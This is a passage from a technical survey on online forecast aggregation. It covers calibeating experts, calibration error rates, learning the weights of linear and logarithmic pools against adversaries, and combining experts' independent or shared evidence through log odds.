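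In a version of Foster and Hart's proof for yes-or-no events, the forecaster uses only the eleven values 0%, 10%, …, 100% and records how often the event has followed each. If some value equals its past frequency, or is still unused, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, so there must be two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. For example, if the event has followed 46% of the "40%" forecasts and 48% of the "50%" forecasts, the lower value has been 6 points too low and the higher 2 points too high. The forecaster then says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so that the errors cancel on average.

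Whatever happens next, the expected Brier loss of this draw is at most 0.0025 higher than if the forecaster had announced the matching past frequency, 46% or 48%. The next proof shows that announcing past frequencies is almost as good as knowing the final ones, so the average calibration error ends up at 0.0025 or less. A finer grid reduces this error further. The forecaster doesn't need to check the current weather or consult the experts.

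### Learning the correct label

Foster and Hart's simplest way to calibeat an expert is to replace each forecast with the frequency of the event in earlier rounds where the expert gave the same forecast. The table applies this rule to five rounds in which the expert says 90%. The first round has no earlier rounds to average, so the aggregator copies the expert's forecast.

| Outcome | Expert's Brier loss | Running average | Its Brier loss |
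|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| no | 0.81 | 100% | 1.00 |
| yes | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| yes | 0.01 | 67% | 0.11 |
| no | 0.81 | 75% | 0.56 |
| Total | 1.65 | | 1.93 |

Saying 60% every time would have lost 1.20, so the running average has an excess of 0.73 and is still behind the expert.

The excess grows very slowly, however. When outcome number i joins a bin whose earlier outcomes averaged m, the aggregator loses (y − m)². The total squared distance of the outcomes from their own average, which is the loss of the best constant forecast, rises by (1 − 1/i)(y − m)². The excess therefore grows by (y − m)²/i, which is at most 1/i, and after n rounds it is at most

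1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≤ 1 + ln n

Over 1,000 rounds in which the expert forecasts 90%, the expert's total loss is 330 and the best constant forecast's is 240, while the running average's is at most 247.9. With these frequencies, the running average's guaranteed maximum loss is lower than the expert's loss from about round 56. Foster and Hart also show that no method can guarantee that its loss in excess of the best constant forecast's grows more slowly than ln n.

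The rule uses only the fact that the expert gave the same report before, not the number 90% itself, so it would work equally well for an expert who said "likely" or "a red day".

A plain running average fails under log loss, because the forecast of 100% in the second round would have incurred an infinite loss. A standard remedy is to add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the record, which gives a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k events in n rounds. This is the Bayesian mixture of all constant forecasts from 0 to 1, and its total loss over n rounds exceeds that of the best constant forecast by at most ln(n + 1).

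### A separate learner for each forecast value

Chen and colleagues show that the argument extends from running averages to any learner whose regret against the best constant forecast is at most α(n) after n rounds, where α is a concave function such as 1 + ln n or √n. A separate copy of the learner is used for each distinct value q that the expert forecasts. The copy for q makes forecasts only in the n_q rounds in which the expert's forecast is q.

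1. The expert's total refinement is a sum with one term for each value q. The term is the lowest loss that any constant forecast would have had in the rounds with report q.
2. By assumption, the loss of copy q exceeds this term by at most α(n_q). Adding up the copies, the aggregator's total loss exceeds the total refinement by at most the sum of the α(n_q).
3. The numbers n_q add up to T. Because α is concave, the sum is largest when they are all equal.

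With |Q| for the number of distinct values, the result is

aggregator's total loss ≤ expert's total refinement + |Q| α(T/|Q|)

The excess is at most |Q|(1 + ln(T/|Q|)) for Brier loss and is of the same order for log loss. For bounded proper losses in general, it is of order √(|Q|T).

The reduction also works in the other direction, so calibeating is exactly as hard as learning |Q| constants. An adversary can choose the hardest outcomes separately for each forecast value, so that the outcomes after "90%" give no information about those after "80%". The aggregator then faces |Q| unrelated problems and incurs extra loss on each.

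### Adding a layer for several experts

To calibeat N experts at once, which Foster and Hart call multi-calibeating, the aggregator must match whichever expert has the lowest refinement. Chen and colleagues recalibrate each expert separately and pass the N recalibrated forecasts to an expert algorithm such as exponential weights. The two excesses add up. With the Aggregating Algorithm on top of running averages, the total excess under Brier loss is at most

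(ln N)/2 + |Q|(1 + ln(T/|Q|))

The aggregator should recalibrate each expert's forecasts before combining them. Suppose that over 1,000 days expert A always says 50%, while expert B says 25% on every rainy day and 75% on every dry one. A's total squared loss is 250 and B's is 562.5. An aggregator who applies exponential weights to the raw forecasts soon gives A nearly all the weight. The combined forecast is then so close to 50% every day that rounding hides B's perfect separation of rainy days from dry ones. If the aggregator recalibrates first, the total loss is guaranteed to be at most 14.8.

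Under both Brier and log loss, the excess is of order ln N + |Q| ln T, and Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ln N + |Q| ln(T/|Q|). The first term comes from the ordinary expert problem, because an expert's refinement is never higher than the expert's loss and is therefore at least as hard to match. The second term comes from the case where all experts give identical reports, which reduces the task to calibeating one of them.

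In earlier methods, the excess loss grew much faster with the number of experts. Foster and Hart's rates were of order (N + |Q|) ln T and √(NT) + |Q| ln T. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2021) reduced the dependence on N to a power of its logarithm, but its excess loss grew as T^(3/4). Its aggregator was also calibrated, which the two-layer method does not ensure. For 1,000 experts with eleven forecast values each and 10,000 rounds, the three older formulas give about 9,300, 3,300 and 5,400, ignoring constants and the omitted logarithms. The new one gives about 108. For comparison, always forecasting 50% would give a total loss of 2,500.

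### When the aggregator must be calibrated too

An aggregator can calibeat every expert and still be badly calibrated. In the earlier example with rain only on odd days, suppose the sole expert says 50% every day. Before each odd day, the record contains equally many wet and dry days, so the running average, which the aggregator uses as its forecast, is exactly 50%. Before each even day, the average is a little higher. The aggregator's average loss approaches 0.25, which matches the expert's refinement, yet it rains every time the aggregator says 50%.

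Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee for people who act on the forecasts. Under any bounded payoff, someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability could not have gained, in the long run, by switching to a different action whenever the forecast took a particular value.

Foster and Hart also prove that a calibrated forecaster has vanishing calibration error under every bounded proper loss, but that calibeating under Brier loss does not guarantee calibeating under other losses, because two losses can rank the same sortings differently. Suppose one calibrated forecaster says 10% on half of the days and 90% on the rest, while another is certain, and right, on 64% of days and says 50% on the others. Both have a refinement of 0.09 under Brier loss, but under log loss the first does worse, with 0.325 against 0.250. Running averages avoid this problem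 for all proper losses whose slope, as the forecast changes, is bounded.

For yes-or-no events and Brier loss, Chen and colleagues gave the first algorithm that is calibrated and keeps the excess at ln N + |Q| ln T. It mixes a calibration method with the recalibrated experts, using an expert algorithm to set the mixture. This expert algorithm is deliberately designed to have regret of at most a constant against the recalibrated experts and about √T against the calibration method. The overall algorithm's total squared calibration error is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

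Calibration alone is possible with a total squared error of about T^(1/3), so Chen and colleagues asked whether an aggregator could attain the best rates for calibration and excess loss at once. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) partly answered this in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*. Their aggregator recalibrates each expert with running averages, merges the results with an expert algorithm, and then calibrates the merged forecast while adding little to its loss. The total squared calibration error and total excess loss are then both about T^(1/3), provided |Q| is no larger than about T^(1/3). When |Q| is near that limit, this excess loss is no worse than the best separate rate, |Q| ln T. When the experts use only a few values, the excess loss still grows as T^(1/3) instead of ln T, and whether an aggregator can attain both best rates in that case is unknown.

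Hu and colleagues also prove that the last stage cannot be much faster. Any method needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to reach an average absolute calibration error of ε with an excess loss of at most ε² per round. Their proof uses a case in which the incoming forecasts cycle through a grid of values and are exactly the true probabilities. No method can do much better than copying these forecasts, but chance alone keeps the observed frequencies away from them until each value has come up about 1/ε² times.

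In an experiment, Hu and colleagues used a neural network that tells cats from dogs as the only expert. They showed it 2,000 pictures 100 times each and, from the halfway point, reversed each label with probability 20%. The network's average absolute calibration error was 0.154. Running averages reduced it to 0.058, and adding the final stage brought it down to 0.013. The repetition made the task easier than most real ones, because even a very precise forecast came up 100 times.

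### The best rates for online calibration

How quickly a forecaster can become calibrated depends on the error measure. The table gives the total error over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Error measure | Best guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: distance between forecast and frequency, times the number of rounds, summed over forecast values | T^0.663 | T^0.543 |
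| Squared: the same with squared distances | T^(1/3) | T^0.087 |
| Smooth: nearby forecast values count as nearly the same | √T | √T |

Foster and Vohra's rate for the absolute error was T^(2/3), which comes from balancing two sources of error. With m forecast values, rounding contributes about T/m and chance about √(mT), and these are equal when m is T^(1/3). Nobody improved on this exponent for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, then lowered it by an unspecified amount, and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, found an efficient algorithm with an exponent below 2/3. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, proved the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound by about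 5% if the constants are equal.

These advances rest on a game played on a row of cells. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other player may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, then writes a plus or a minus in it. The pointing player wants many signs to survive. A cell represents a narrow range of forecasts, a sign represents an accumulated error in one direction, and erasing a sign represents an opportunity to cancel an old error. Good strategies for the writing player yield forecasting methods, and Dagan and colleagues used good strategies for the pointing player to prove the lower bound of T^0.54389.

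For the squared error, the grid method described earlier gives an error of about T^(1/3) if the forecaster uses about T^(1/3) values. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same rate by minimizing swap regret, which is how much a forecaster could have reduced their loss by replacing each forecast value with a better one. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) extends this rate to log loss. The lower bound in the table follows from the one for the absolute error, because an average of squares is at least the square of the average.

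With both measures, tiny changes to the forecasts can ruin a good score. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that saying 50% every time has no calibration error if half of the events happen. Changing each forecast by a different tiny amount puts every round in its own bin, which makes the error proportional to T. The smooth error avoids this by adding up the differences between outcome and forecast with weights that may vary only gradually with the forecast. On the alternating wet and dry days, it correctly treats "50%" and "50.1%" as the same forecast.

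Qiao and Zheng showed in 2024 that a smooth error of order √T is achievable, and Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can guarantee a smaller order. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove this. Their total deviates from its expected value by about √T, but Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster can offset past deviations with slightly biased forecasts, which keeps the smooth error far below √T. Ji and Gu instead used an adversary who responds to the forecaster's past errors. If the event has happened more often than the forecasts implied, the adversary raises its probability, so a forecaster who tries to correct the imbalance moves away from the true probability. Once the imbalance reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, and the forecaster can never reduce it.

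### What recalibration costs

Learning a separate label for each forecast value can add a lot of loss when experts use many different values. If no forecast repeats, the refinement is zero, which no aggregator can match on coin tosses. The aggregator can round the reports, but this merges forecasts that may need different labels. If the true frequency changes by at most one percentage point when the forecast changes by one point, merging forecasts within a range of width g adds at most g²/4 to the loss per round. For one expert and 10,000 rounds, the bounds under Brier loss are as follows.

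| Rounding | Distinct values | Cost of learning | Cost of rounding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 20% | 6 | 51 | 100 | 151 |
| Nearest 10% | 11 | 86 | 25 | 111 |
| Nearest 5% | 21 | 150 | 6 | 157 |
| Nearest 1% | 101 | 565 | 0.25 | 565 |
| Nearest 0.1% | 1,001 | 3,305 | 0.0025 | 3,305 |

The last bound is larger than the loss of 2,500 from always forecasting 50%. Choosing among ten experts adds only 1.15. Most of the extra loss that multi-calibeating allows therefore comes from recalibration, and an aggregator with a short record has good reason to use coarse categories.

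Recalibrating experts who are already calibrated can also weaken the guarantee. In the rain example, both experts are calibrated and each loses 600 over 2,700 days. The two-layer method guarantees a loss of at most 616.8, compared with 600.35 for the Aggregating Algorithm on the raw reports, because its bound includes the extra loss from learning labels that were right from the start. The aggregator can avoid most of this increase by giving the expert algorithm both the raw and the recalibrated version of each expert, which raises the number of experts from two to four and gives a bound of 600.69.

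None of these methods comes near the loss of 400 that a forecaster would incur by using the frequency of rain given both reports. Multi-calibeating recalibrates each expert separately and then matches the best of them, so its benchmark never combines evidence from two experts. Foster and Hart's original approach to several experts does combine their evidence, because it keeps a running average for each forecast profile. In the rain example there are only three profiles, and the approach guarantees a loss of at most 423.4. With N experts who use |Q| values each, there can be |Q|^N profiles.

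## Learning the weights of a pool

The best single expert is a low standard when a mixture of experts beats all of them. *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs* (Blum and Kalai, 1999) gives an example with two stocks. One stock's price never changes, and the other's alternately halves and doubles. Holding either stock earns nothing in the long run. An investor who rebalances to equal amounts of both after every period multiplies their money by 3/4 and then by 3/2, so it grows by an eighth every two periods.

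A linear pool can have a lower total log loss than every expert in it. Suppose that one expert always says 50%, while a second gives the actual outcome a probability of 25% in odd rounds and 100% in even ones. Over 1,000 rounds, each expert has a total log loss of 693. A linear pool with equal weights gives the actual outcome 37.5% in odd rounds and 75% in even ones, so its total log loss is 634.

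Many researchers therefore ask the aggregator to do almost as well as the best fixed weights in hindsight.

### Spreading the bets over all possible weights

Under log loss, learning the weights of a linear pool is the same problem as investing. Each expert corresponds to a stock that, in every round, keeps a fraction of its value equal to the probability the expert gave to what happened. An investor who rebalances to fixed weights before every round then keeps a fraction equal to the probability that the linear pool with those weights gave to what happened. If the investor starts with one dollar, the pool's total log loss is minus the logarithm of what remains. Exponential weights with η = 1 correspond to dividing the dollar equally among the stocks and never rebalancing. Kalnishkan (2009) explains the Aggregating Algorithm in such financial terms.

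Cover's universal portfolio (1991) instead divides the dollar among all possible sets of fixed weights. No money moves between the shares, so the shares with good weights come to hold most of the money. In forecasting terms, the aggregator averages all the linear pools, weighting each in proportion to the probability it gave to the record so far. Blum and Kalai prove in three steps that this works.

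1. Let w* be the best weights, and mix them with any other weights z to get (1 − a)w* + az. In every round, the pool with the mixed weights gives the outcome at least 1 − a times the probability that the best pool gives it. Over T rounds the factor is at least (1 − a)^T.
2. The mixed weights for all possible z form a copy of the whole set of weights, shrunk by the factor a in each of N − 1 dimensions. They therefore receive a fraction a^(N−1) of the dollar.
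3. With a = 1/(T + 1), the factor (1 − a)^T is more than 1/e. The universal portfolio therefore ends with at least 1/(e(T + 1)^(N−1)) times as much money as the best pool.

Taking logarithms gives a regret of at most (N − 1) ln(T + 1) + 1, and a more careful average over a removes the final 1. For two experts and 1,000 rounds, this tighter bound is 6.9, so in the example above the aggregator's total loss is at least 52 lower than either expert's.

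In *Universal Portfolio Selection*, Vovk and Watkins (1998) studied experts who recommend whole portfolios, and the Aggregating Algorithm again has a regret of order ln T. Putting more of the initial dollar on extreme weights roughly halves Cover's bound, and according to *Online Learning* (2019) the result is optimal up to an additive constant. Computing the average exactly takes time that grows like T^(N−1), so Blum and Kalai suggest averaging over a random sample of weights. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022) gives an algorithm with a regret of order N ln(T + N) that needs only about N²T + N³ operations per round.

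The three-step proof also works for Brier loss, because it uses only the fact that e^(−η × loss) is concave in the weights. With η = 1/2, the regret against the best linear pool is at most 2(N − 1) ln(T + 1). In the rain example, this bound is 15.8 over 2,700 days. The best linear pool has a total loss of 550, so the aggregator's total loss is at most 565.8, compared with 600 for the best expert.

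### A matching pool for each proper loss

These results take the linear pool as given. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, argue that the choice of pool should follow from the loss. For a proper loss ℓ, define

g(p) = ℓ(p, 0) − ℓ(p, 1)

This is how much more a forecaster who says p loses if the event does not happen than if it does. The quasi-arithmetic pool for that loss is the forecast p that satisfies

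g(p) = w_1 g(p_1) + … + w_N g(p_N)

The aggregator converts the reports to the scale g, averages them and converts the result back. For Brier loss, g(p) = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, so the matching pool is linear. For log loss, g(p) is the log odds of p, so the matching pool is logarithmic. In one of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, three weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 35% and the logarithmic pool gives 30.7%.

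The main justification for quasi-arithmetic pools compares the pool with following one expert at random, where expert i is chosen with probability w_i. The pool's advantage is the expected loss of this random choice minus the pool's loss. The equation for g makes this advantage the same whichever outcome occurs, and no other forecast guarantees as large an advantage. A forecast that did would lose no more than the pool under either outcome, so someone who believed the pool's forecast could report the other one without increasing their expected loss, which is impossible under Brier and log loss.

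The table shows the advantages under log loss when two experts with equal weights report 0.1% and 50%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, 3.1% | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Linear pool, 25.05% | 2.416 | 0.059 |

For the linear pool under Brier loss, the advantage is the weighted variance of the reports. For the logarithmic pool under log loss, it is

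−ln(p_1^w_1 × … × p_N^w_N + (1 − p_1)^w_1 × … × (1 − p_N)^w_N)

The logarithmic pool's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses minus a term that Balsubramani (2026), in *The concentration game*, calls the coincidence discount. The discount is never negative, and it is zero only if all experts with positive weight agree.

The max-min argument concerns improvement over a randomly chosen expert and does not show that the pooled forecast is close to the right one. When all experts report the same probability, every quasi-arithmetic pool returns that probability, even if their evidence differs. Neyman and Roughgarden accept that when experts reach the same small probability from different evidence, an even smaller probability may be sensible. A logarithmic pool can produce that smaller probability only if its weights sum to more than one.

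### Learning the weights by gradient descent

Matching the pool to the loss also makes the weights easier to learn, because the loss is then a convex function of them. For yes-or-no events the reason is short. Let z be the weighted average of the g(p_i), let p be the pooled forecast, and let H(q) be the expected loss of someone who believes and reports q. Since the loss is proper, this person cannot gain by reporting p instead:

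H(q) ≤ qℓ(p, 1) + (1 − q)ℓ(p, 0) = ℓ(p, 0) − qz

The two sides are equal when q = p. If the event does not happen, the pool's loss is therefore the maximum of H(q) + qz over all q. Each q gives a straight line in z, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. If the event happens, the loss is lower by z, and subtracting a linear term keeps it convex. Since z is linear in the weights, the loss is convex in the weights too.

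When the pool does not match the loss, the loss may not be convex in the weights. Suppose two experts report 10% and 50%, and the event happens. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 25%, and its Brier loss of 0.5625 is more than the experts' average loss of 0.53, which convexity would rule out. Some mismatched pairs are still convex, such as the linear pool with log loss.

Online gradient descent uses convexity as follows. After each round, the aggregator moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced that round's loss fastest. It then replaces them with the nearest weights that are not negative and sum to one. If η is the step size and D the distance between the initial weights and the best ones, the standard bound is

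regret ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2) × (sum of the squared gradient lengths)

If the gradients have bounded length, a step size proportional to 1/√T makes both terms of order √T. Neyman and Roughgarden's bound for Brier loss is 3√(NT/2) on the single-probability scale. For the 2,700 days of the rain example it is 156, ten times the bound for exponential weights over all pools. The gradient-descent guarantee becomes better than the best expert's loss after about 26,000 days, compared with about 710 for exponential weights. But gradient descent takes much less computation, and it works with the matching pool for any bounded proper loss.

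### How one report can ruin a logarithmic pool

Log loss is unbounded, so this argument does not cover it. For the logarithmic pool under log loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to expert i's weight is

d_i,t = (p_t − y_t) ln(p_i,t/(1 − p_i,t))

This is the pool's error times the expert's log odds, and log odds have no limit.

Neyman and Roughgarden show in their paper on unbounded losses that an adversary can make the aggregator lose far more than the better expert. Suppose the aggregator must set the weights before seeing the reports and gives expert 1 a weight w of at least 1/2 in the first round. The adversary makes expert 1 report e^(−T) and expert 2 report 50%, and then makes the event happen. The pool's log odds are about −wT, so its loss is about wT, which is at least T/2. Expert 2 loses only 0.69 in that round and nothing afterwards, because it gives a probability of 100%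 to whatever outcome occurs in each later round. Even if the aggregator copies expert 2 from then on, it cannot reduce the gap.

With 100 rounds and equal initial weights, the first loss is 50 and the regret is at least 49.3. Choosing the weights at random does not help either, because the loss is convex and so random weights lose at least as much on average as their mean would. Under the same attack, the linear pool with equal weights forecasts 25% and loses only 1.39.

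Designers of data-compression programs had already used this kind of learning. PAQ7 predicts the next bit of a file by combining several models' log odds, and it adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Mattern (2013), in *Linear and Geometric Mixtures*, proved that a method of this kind has regret of order √T against the best fixed weights if the best pool's total loss grows no faster than T. The proof also requires the squared gradient to be at most a constant multiple of the loss. In the attack above, the gradient is about T and the loss about T/2, so the constant would need to be about 2T, and the bound would be useless.

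An aggregator could meet Mattern's conditions by raising reports below 1% to 1% and lowering reports above 99% to 99%. The guarantee's benchmark would then use the altered reports too, so it would no longer reflect an expert's ability to tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million.

### An adversary with calibrated experts

Neyman and Roughgarden restrict the adversary instead. Each round has four steps.

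1. The aggregator announces the weights.
2. The adversary, who knows the weights, chooses a joint probability distribution for the reports and the outcome. Under this distribution every expert must be calibrated, so that the event has probability p given that expert i reports p.
3. Chance draws the reports and the outcome from the distribution.
4. The aggregator incurs the log loss of the logarithmic pool with the announced weights.

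The adversary may choose a new distribution in every round and fully controls how the experts' reports are correlated. The experts may all copy one another, or their reports may be related as in the rain example. The number of free parameters in a joint distribution grows exponentially with the number of experts, while the number of calibration constraints grows only linearly. Since chance is now involved, the guarantee concerns expected regret.

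The e^(−T) attack fails under these rules because an event to which expert 1 gives probability e^(−T) happens with that probability. More generally, a calibrated expert gives the actual outcome a probability of q or less with probability at most 2q, because each of the two outcomes contributes at most q. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the chance that any expert gives the actual outcome a probability below one in a billion in any round is at most 1 in 50,000.

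Neyman and Roughgarden defend the assumption by noting that experts who apply Bayes' rule correctly are calibrated, and that studies have found neural networks trained with log loss to be calibrated on many tasks. They also cite Foster and Vohra's theorem on ignorant forecasters. This is weaker support, because the theorem concerns frequencies over a long record, while the adversary's experts must be calibrated in every round. For example, someone who says 50% on a day when rain is certain is not calibrated under that day's distribution, however good their long-run record.

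### Mirror descent and the potential argument

The algorithm is a form of mirror descent, which takes gradient steps on a transformed scale. The aggregator starts with equal weights and picks a number α between 0 and 1/2. After each round it updates every weight by the rule

w_i,t+1^(α−1) = w_i,t^(α−1) + η d_i,t + c

where c is the same for all experts and makes the new weights sum to one. The exponent α − 1 is negative, so an expert with a positive derivative tends to lose weight. The step size η is proportional to 1/(√T ln T), and the algorithm reduces it in the unlikely event that some weight becomes extremely small. An update takes time proportional to the number of experts.

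Calibration limits the derivatives in both directions. A large positive d_i,t requires expert i to have given the outcome a tiny probability, which rarely happens. A large negative one requires expert i to have been confident and right while the pool was wrong. The pool can be badly wrong despite expert i's confidence only if another expert was confidently wrong, which is rare, or if expert i has little weight. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, except with a probability of order T^(−11), every derivative in every round satisfies

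−γ/w_i,t ≤ d_i,t ≤ γ, with γ = 24 ln T

The lower limit explains the unusual scale. When an expert's weight w is small, the derivative can be very large, and a plain gradient step could give that expert most of the weight. On the transformed scale, a weight changes roughly in proportion to w^(2−α) times the derivative. Even the largest permitted derivative therefore raises a small weight by an amount proportional to w^(1−α), which is also small.

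The standard analysis of mirror descent bounds the regret by the sum of two terms:

N^(1−α)/(αη) + Σ_t Σ_i d_i,t (w_i,t − w_i,t+1)

The first term is of order √T ln T for a fixed number of experts. The second is harder to bound, because one round can add a lot to it if an expert with little weight is right. Assuming this worst case in every round would make the bound too large.

But the worst case cannot keep recurring. When an expert with little weight turns out to be right, that expert's weight rises, and the adversary has to let it fall again before repeating the trick. Neyman and Roughgarden keep track of this with a potential that has three parts:

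- the value of the second term so far
- an allowance of 19N²γ²η for each remaining round
- −4γ times the sum of the logarithms of the weights

The third term is large when some weights are small, and it falls when they rise. The proof shows that this fall more than offsets what a surprising round adds to the potential, while the allowance offsets what an ordinary round adds, so the potential decreases in every round. The final potential is at least as large as the second term, so the second term cannot exceed the potential's initial value, which is also of order √T ln T.

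The expected regret is thus of order N^((3−α)/2) √T ln T, and the average regret per round goes to zero. But the constants are large. As long as the derivatives stay within their limits, the explicit bound is (480 + 24/α) N^((3−α)/2) √T ln T. For two experts and the best choice of α, this bound exceeds the total loss from always forecasting 50% until about 1.5 billion rounds have passed. Neyman and Roughgarden report no experiments, so their result shows that the weights can be learned but gives little idea of how fast in practice.

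The theorem also holds if the experts are only roughly calibrated, meaning that for some constant τ and every report, neither outcome is more than τ times as likely as the expert says. With τ = 2, events that an expert rates at 1% may happen up to 2% of the time. Experts may overstate small probabilities by any factor. The condition is hard to check for very small probabilities, where it matters most, because testing forecasts of one in a million requires millions of them.

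No version of mirror descent with a constant step size can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. Neyman and Roughgarden prove this with one expert who always says 50% and another who says 90% about events that happen 90% of the time. If the step size is below about 1/√T, the aggregator takes at least order √T rounds to shift enough weight to the informed expert, and each of those rounds adds a constant amount of regret. If the step size is larger, the adversary gives the informed role to whichever expert has less weight in each round. The weights then keep swinging, and equal weights would have done better by at least order √T. The proof does not rule out faster learning by other methods.

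### Weights that depend on the current reports

The e^(−T) attack works only because the aggregator must choose the weights before seeing the reports. Neyman and Roughgarden impose this rule because an aggregator who sees the reports first can produce almost any forecast by adjusting the weights. For example, if the experts say 90% and 50%, a logarithmic pool with a weight of 0.39 on the first gives 70%, the same forecast as the equal-weight linear pool. The rule ensures that the algorithm learns weights for a logarithmic pool, but an aggregator who only wants accurate forecasts has no reason to accept it.

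Without the rule, Cover's idea also works for logarithmic pools. The aggregator averages the forecasts of all logarithmic pools, weighting each in proportion to the probability it gave to the record so far. For yes-or-no events, this average is always the forecast of some logarithmic pool, but that pool's weights depend on the current reports. In the first round of the attack with T = 100, the pools that give expert 1 very little weight keep the average forecast up at 0.69%, so the loss is 4.97 instead of 50.

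Blum and Kalai's proof needs only one change. Let K be the highest log loss of any expert in any round. By Balsubramani's identity, no logarithmic pool loses more than the weighted average of the experts' losses, so no pool ever loses more than K in a round. By convexity, the weights (1 − a)w* + az then lose at most aK more per round than the best weights w*. With a = 1/(KT), this gives

regret ≤ (N − 1) ln(KT) + 1

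In the attack, K is 100 and the bound is 10.2. The experts do not have to be calibrated or honest, but they must never give the actual outcome a probability of zero, because that would make K infinite. Balsubramani points out that any guarantee for online convex optimization also applies to the weights of a logarithmic pool. For weights set in advance, the usual guarantees still require a limit on the gradients, and the attack violates that limit.

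Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, had proved a closely related result. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of its inputs as the log odds of an event. If the inputs are the experts' log odds, it is a logarithmic pool whose weights may be negative and need not sum to one. Earlier work had shown that learners who choose their weights before seeing the inputs can have regret of order √T when the benchmark's weights may be as large as ln T. Foster and colleagues avoided this limit by averaging over all weights.

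The remaining obstacle is computing time. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) compares the main methods for inputs of bounded size. In the table, B is the maximum length of the benchmark's weight vector. All figures omit constants, and those for computing time also omit logarithms and the dependence on N.

| Method | Weights set in advance? | Regret | Total computing time |
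|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | yes | B√T | T |
| Online Newton step | yes | N e^B ln T | T |
| AIOLI | no | NB ln T | B²T |
| Average over all weights, uniform start (Foster and colleagues) | no | N ln(BT) | B^18 T^37 |
| Average over all weights, Gaussian start (Di Gennaro and colleagues) | no | N ln(BT) | B³T⁵ |

Di Gennaro and colleagues reduced the running time by starting from a bell-shaped distribution over all weights, which is easier to sample from than a uniform distribution with a sharp boundary. But the time still grows as T⁵, which is 10^15 for 1,000 rounds. With two or three experts, an aggregator can avoid this computation by treating a grid of several hundred fixed pools as the experts.

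Setting weights in advance still makes sense if the aggregator has promised each expert a share of the reward or has to publish the weights before the forecasts arrive. In those cases a logarithmic pool needs calibrated experts or a limit on extreme reports. If the weights don't have to be set in advance, the aggregator can closely match the best logarithmic pool without either condition. Over the 2,700 days of the rain example, the average over all logarithmic pools has a total log loss at most 9 higher than the best pool's 1,613. But forecasting the frequency of rain given both reports would have a total log loss of only 1,146.

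## Learning the forecast that uses all the experts' evidence

When two experts both forecast 70%, every linear or logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one also gives 70%. If their evidence is separate, the fully informed forecast, which uses every expert's evidence, may be well above or below that. This forecast is therefore the most demanding benchmark for an aggregator. Guo and colleagues note that such a benchmark assumes knowledge of the whole process that generates the data. An aggregator starts without that knowledge and has to learn what it can from the record.

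### Adding up independent evidence

Suppose that all experts start from the same prior μ, the probability of the event before anyone sees any evidence, and let L_0 = ln(μ/(1 − μ)). By Bayes' rule, expert i's signal adds an amount e_i to the log odds, where e_i is the logarithm of the signal's likelihood ratio. The log odds of the expert's report are therefore

L_i = L_0 + e_i

If the signals are conditionally independent, the probability of seeing all of them, given the outcome, is the product of their separate probabilities. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so the amounts e_i add up. The fully informed forecast p satisfies

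ln(p/(1 − p)) = L_0 + (L_1 − L_0) + … + (L_N − L_0)

Arieli and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Robert Bordley for this formula.

With a prior of 1/2, L_0 is zero. Two reports of 70% have odds of 7/3 each, so the combined odds are 49/9 and the combined forecast is 49/58, or about 84.5%. Other priors give very different combined forecasts for the same two reports.

| Prior | Combined forecast from two reports of 70% |
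|---|---|
| 30% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 37.7% |

If two experts both report 70% and the prior is also 70%, neither has learned anything. If the prior is 90%, both have evidence against the event, and combining that evidence takes the forecast far below 70%. As *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out, every report contains the prior's log odds. Adding the log odds of N reports therefore counts the prior N times, so the aggregator has to subtract N − 1 copies.

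Adding up the evidence gives the exact answer in an example from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), although it overshot in the earlier example of a coin with unknown bias. A coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two forecasters each see a different toss land heads. Each puts the probability of a two-headed coin at 2/3. The tosses are independent given the type of coin, so the formula correctly gives 4/5.

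### Evidence that experts share

Experts often share evidence. For example, two weather services may use readings from the same instruments. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, propose a model that allows this. There are m conditionally independent signals, and each expert sees a fixed subset of them. The entry A_ij of a matrix A is 1 if expert i sees signal j, and 0 otherwise. Experts are honest, share a prior and apply Bayes' rule.

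Let z_j be the amount that signal j adds to the log odds. The formula for independent evidence now applies to the signals instead of the experts:

expert i: L_i − L_0 = A_i1 z_1 + … + A_im z_m

fully informed forecast: L* − L_0 = z_1 + … + z_m

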